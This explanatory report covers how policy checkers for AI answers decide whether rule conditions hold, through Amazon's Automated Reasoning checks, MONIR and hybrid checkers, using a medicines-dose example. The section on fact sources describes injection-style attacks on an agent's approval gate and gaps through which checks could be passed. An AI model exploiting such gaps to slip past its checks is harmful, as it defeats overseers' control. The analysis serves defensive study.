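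Every kind of checker needs to establish whether a rule's conditions hold, even if the rule itself has no truth value. Amazon's solver needs a value for `statesDose`, and Cedar needs the same attribute in the context. Input/output logic treats no rule as true, but out1's output still depends on whether *d* or not-*d* is among the facts, and "this answer states a dose" is an ordinary statement with a truth value. A judge model also decides whether the conditions hold, often without reporting this as a separate step.

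### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for this kind of uncertainty. A general word such as "dose" clearly covers "take 400 mg" and clearly doesn't cover a pharmacy's opening hours. The cases in between are ones that nobody had in mind when writing the rule. A longer definition settles some of them, but it uses other general words that also have unclear cases.

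Even a plain condition can have this problem. For example, Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules and judge model often gave different results on whether one "yes" from a customer confirms several changes.

Other terms are vague on purpose. Wiles's examples are "reasonable", "good faith" and "material", which leave room for context and changing social norms. "Harmful" does the same in many AI policies. Wiles uses "open texture" for these terms too, but a company should handle them differently from terms that are unintentionally vague. It can decide whether "take what your doctor usually gives you" states a dose and add the decision to the policy. But a fixed list of harmful answers would leave out the unforeseen harms that the word "harmful" was chosen to cover.

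A single rule can contain conditions of both kinds. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) uses the German law against incitement to hatred as a test case. The law has three main conditions: a post must incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures, target a protected group or one of its members, and be suited to disturbing the public peace. The second condition is fairly definite because the law lists the kinds of group it protects. But deciding whether a post incites hatred can require weighing human dignity against freedom of expression.

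One post in the dataset called for "German potatoes", a slang term for ethnic Germans, to be wiped out. Von Cossel concludes that it calls for violence against a protected group but isn't punishable under this provision. Ethnic Germans are the majority in Germany and face no realistic threat of exclusion, so the post isn't suited to disturbing the public peace.

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes a proposal, based on Hart's legal theory, to let logic engines handle "easy cases" under clear rules. But somebody first has to recognise that a case is easy, which requires judging how its facts fit the rule.

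### From raw text to categories

Constitutive rules connect raw facts to the categories that other rules use. In Wiles's example, anyone who has signed a contract counts as an employee, and employees may enter the office. The company could adopt the rule "An answer that specifies an amount of medicine to take counts as stating a dose". R1, R2 and R3 would then share this definition, and the company could revise it in one place.

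Under this definition, "Take two tablets" states a dose. It is still unclear whether the reply about the doctor does, because referring to an amount might count as specifying it. Changing "specifies" to "names in figures or words" would exclude that reply. However many such rules the company adds, a person or program must still check the last rule's condition against the text itself.

The available categories also limit what a formal policy can express. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates English requirements into a logic about the order of events, found that missing basic propositions were the main obstacle to formalizing driving law.

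Tax software avoids most of this difficulty because its inputs are mostly numbers that are already digital and can be traced to source documents. Wiles says that when the result is illegal, it is usually because someone has manipulated how real events are assigned to accounting categories, not because the software has miscalculated. For example, a restaurant bill shows what a dinner cost but not whether it was a business expense, so somebody has to classify the dinner before the software can calculate the tax.

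The condition of R4 is almost as easy to check as the conditions in tax law, because a program can look up a licence number in a register. The condition of R2 is harder to check because it depends on what a sentence means.

### How Amazon's product fills in the variables

In Automated Reasoning checks, language models decide whether a rule's conditions hold when they translate a question and answer into variables. According to AWS, the accuracy of the translation depends most on how well the customer has described the variables. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. A better description includes instructions to convert years to months and to use 0 for new hires. The description of `statesDose` would also have to specify whether a reference to the doctor's usual amount counts as stating a dose.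 This makes the description a kind of constitutive rule, although it is in English and the solver never uses it.

Several models translate the same text independently, and each produces premises and claims. An, Bayless and colleagues define the confidence in a translated claim as the share of translations that support it. A translation supports the claim if it implies the claim is true given the premises, and doesn't contradict those premises. A solver makes the comparison, so two formulas can match even if they are written differently. In the example about the park, two of three models might translate the chatbot's answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed". The product would return both translations, with confidence scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

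The customer chooses a threshold, and only translations that reach it get a definite verdict. For the rest, the product returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, up to two competing readings, and scenarios that show how they differ. AWS ranks this verdict as more severe than INVALID. A higher threshold gives fewer definite verdicts but makes them more reliable, as An, Bayless and colleagues found in the same test that gave 99.4% soundness:

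| Setting | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Right approvals (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| No redundant translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) |
| At least two of three models agree | 14 | 191 (16.9%) |
| All three models agree (the default) | 10 | 169 (14.9%) |

Requiring all three models to agree removed 63% of the wrong approvals made without redundant translation, but also 47% of the right ones. The share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. Agreement is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that a translation is right, since models can make the same mistake. If all three translated the reply about the doctor as stating no dose, the confidence would be 1.0, even if the company would have decided that the reply did state one.

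A translation can also leave out a relevant fact. In AWS's example, a student has a fake doctor's note, but the models may translate the premise as just "has a doctor's note". If the policy allows late homework with a note, the solver then returns VALID, which is correct for the translated premise.

AWS expects the product to list "fake doctor's note" among the untranslated premises. An application that checks only the verdict would miss this, because VALID covers only what the models translated. The same could happen with R4 if a user wrote, "I'm logged in as a verified clinician, but it's my flatmate's account." A policy with a variable for verification but none for who is using the account could treat the user as a clinician.

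### Keeping the evidence for and against a fact

Amazon's product gives no definite verdict when its translations disagree too much. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, June 2026) presents MONIR, a system that keeps conflicting evidence and continues to reason with it. MONIR is designed to check products against technical standards before final testing, when evidence may be missing, or documents, simulations and experts may contradict one another.

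MONIR stores the evidence for each fact separately from the evidence against it, which gives four readings:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| No | No | No information |
| Yes | Yes | Conflict |

These readings apply to facts and to whatever MONIR works out from them, such as whether a rule's condition holds. Labels such as O for obligation and F for prohibition belong to the outputs of rules and are never true or false. MONIR therefore agrees with input/output logic about norms but allows for more uncertainty about facts. The medicines policy could look like this:

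- R1: ⊤ ⇒ F(dose)
- R2: dose ⇒ O(warning)
- R3: ¬dose ⇒ F(warning)
- R4: verified ⇒ exempt(R1)

R4 has to be an exemption, because MONIR would report an explicit permission to state a dose as a conflict with R1.

The evidence about a rule's condition determines the rule's state. The rule is *pending* if there is no evidence, *out* if there is only evidence against the condition, *applicable* if there is only evidence for it, and *contested* if there is both. A rule can also be *exempted* by another rule. If there is any evidence for the condition and no exemption, MONIR issues the rule's output, even if the rule is contested. An issued duty is *fulfilled* if there is evidence of compliance, *violated* if there is evidence of a breach, and *unknown* if there is neither. A duty can be both fulfilled and violated.

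Suppose the assistant tells a verified clinician, "Two tablets, but check the leaflet first." One reviewer counts the mention of the leaflet as a safety warning and another doesn't. MONIR would handle the answer as follows:

1. There is evidence that the user is verified, so R4 exempts R1.
2. There is only evidence for a dose, so R2 is applicable and R3 is out.
3. R2 issues the obligation O(warning).
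4. There is evidence both for and against a warning, so R2 is both fulfilled and violated.
5. The default reporting policy returns "noncompliant" and "conflicted", and the diagnostics identify the warning as a source of the conflict.

An auditor can see that the compliance verdict depends on whether mentioning the leaflet counts as a warning. The company can also replace the reporting policy, for example with one that sends such cases to a reviewer instead of reporting them as noncompliant.

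Conflicting evidence about a dose affects more rules. If reviewers disagree about whether the reply about the doctor states a dose, R2 and R3 are both contested and MONIR issues both outputs, so a warning is both required and forbidden. MONIR then reports a conflict between the two rules, although the rules are consistent and only the evidence conflicts.

Exemptions need particular care. If nothing is known about whether a user is a clinician, R4 is pending and R1 still applies. An answer that gives a dose is then both "noncompliant" and "undetermined", which is sensible. But if the evidence about her status conflicts, R4 is contested and still exempts her from R1. If the answer has a clear warning, its only verdict is "conflicted", so a gate that blocked only "noncompliant" answers would let it through.

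When the evidence is fixed, MONIR can compute its results in polynomial time. It is harder to work out what could happen once missing facts come in. Yang and colleagues prove that deciding whether some way of filling in the missing facts leads to noncompliance is NP-complete, and that deciding whether every way leads to compliance is coNP-complete. The facts *d*, *w* and *v* have only eight combinations, but 20 missing facts have over a million.

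Yang and colleagues report no experiments. They mention a version for driver-assistance systems but give no results for any real standard, so it is unclear how well MONIR would work on one.

MONIR also needs a source of evidence. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) uses separate prompts to ask a model whether it can verify an answer to a question and whether it can refute it. The two replies could fill MONIR's two records for a fact. A single yes-or-no question would hide the difference between missing and conflicting evidence.

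### Where facts may come from

A company also has to decide which sources its checker should accept facts from. Accepting them only from tool results and users, as Yu and colleagues' gate does, protects against some attacks. An attacker might hide the sentence "The user has approved this transfer" in a document, but if the agent reads and repeats it, the gate still has no approval on record. The gate also applies each customer confirmation to only one attempt, even if that attempt fails. In one run, it blocked the agent from retrying a booking that had failed because of a formatting error.

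Even when the sources are limited, they still have to be interpreted. The gate checks for certain verbs to decide whether a user has asked for a change, and it blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because the request contained none of those verbs. In another test, the user had asked the agent to send an email. The gate counted this as a request for *some* change, so it let the agent create a calendar event that an attacker had ordered. In a third test, the agent deleted file 1, which nobody had asked it to delete, because the number 1 appeared in the user's message as a list number.

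Tool results can also cause the gate to make wrong decisions. Its banking rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get into that history by first sending the user money, but their tests didn't include such an attack. They also say the approach would be weaker with tools that return only free text.

For the medicines policy, the value of *v* should come from the register. A user's message is good evidence of what the user wants, but writing "I'm a cardiologist" does not show that the user is verified. The values of *d* and *w* have to come from the assistant's answer, because they describe that text. The checker should still ignore any labels in the answer that describe its content. For example, it should count "This is general information, not a dose: take two tablets" as stating a dose.

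### Judging the conditions and applying formal rules

In a hybrid checker, a model answers narrow questions such as "Does this answer state a dose?" and the checker applies formal rules to the answers to determine what follows. Von Cossel tested this design on the German hate-speech law, using a method called Rulemapping. A legal researcher arranged the law's conditions in a tree. A model was given short notes from court decisions and legal commentaries and answered yes or no to each basic question, and fixed AND and OR steps combined the answers. The researcher built the tree in about three hours and spent another four or five hours refining it on about 50 cases.

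For comparison, each model also judged the posts from a single long prompt, which contained the law, the definitions and a description in words of how the conditions fit together. The results are for 868 social media posts on which two lay annotators agreed:

| Model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
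| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The tree improved precision for every model. Without it, models often flagged posts for being offensive, or for Holocaust denial, which a different part of the law bans. But with the tree, GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the illegal posts. A single wrong "no" to a required condition makes the whole verdict "no". If a model recognised each of three required conditions 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would miss about 14% of the illegal posts.

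The comparison may also favour the tree. The dataset's creators derived the correct labels by combining annotators' answers about 15 legal elements, much as the tree combines a model's answers. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group. The models are also now old.

In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) automate building a hybrid. Strong models turn a written policy into narrow questions for a small model, functions that extract text or count things, and Python code that combines the results. For R1, the program might run the small model on each sentence separately and check the user's status with ordinary code. Other models look for cases where the program departs from the policy, and the program is then revised. On four policy tasks, SCOPE was the most accurate method in most comparisons. Its verdicts hardly changed when Mazza and Levi repeated a test, while a substantial share of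 the reasoning models' verdicts changed.

A stable program can still make the same mistake every time. A strong model reads the policy and labels the new training cases, so its misreadings can become part of the program. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that they give up formal guarantees to handle policies that no solver accepts.

The main advantage of a hybrid is that an auditor can trace a verdict to particular answers. If the record shows "states a dose: yes; verified clinician: no; breach of R1", a reviewer who disagrees can check the two answers separately. R1, R2 and R3 also use the same value of *d*, so the checker can't treat one answer as containing a dose under R1 but not under R3, as a judge model given the whole policy could. The company can also word the question to reflect some of a rule's purpose. For example, it could specify that explaining a warning on the user's own packet doesn't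 count as carrying a dosing warning, which would prevent the false alarm under R3.

The formal rules can't establish that the model answered the questions correctly, or that it would give the same answer about a similar sentence tomorrow. Judge models disagree about single conditions as well as whole policies. The hybrid therefore helps less when more of a rule's difficulty lies in judging its condition. The medicines policy suits this design well because several of its rules share a few narrow conditions. For "The assistant must not give harmful advice", the formal part is trivial, and the model's answer to "Is this advice harmful?" alone determines the verdict.
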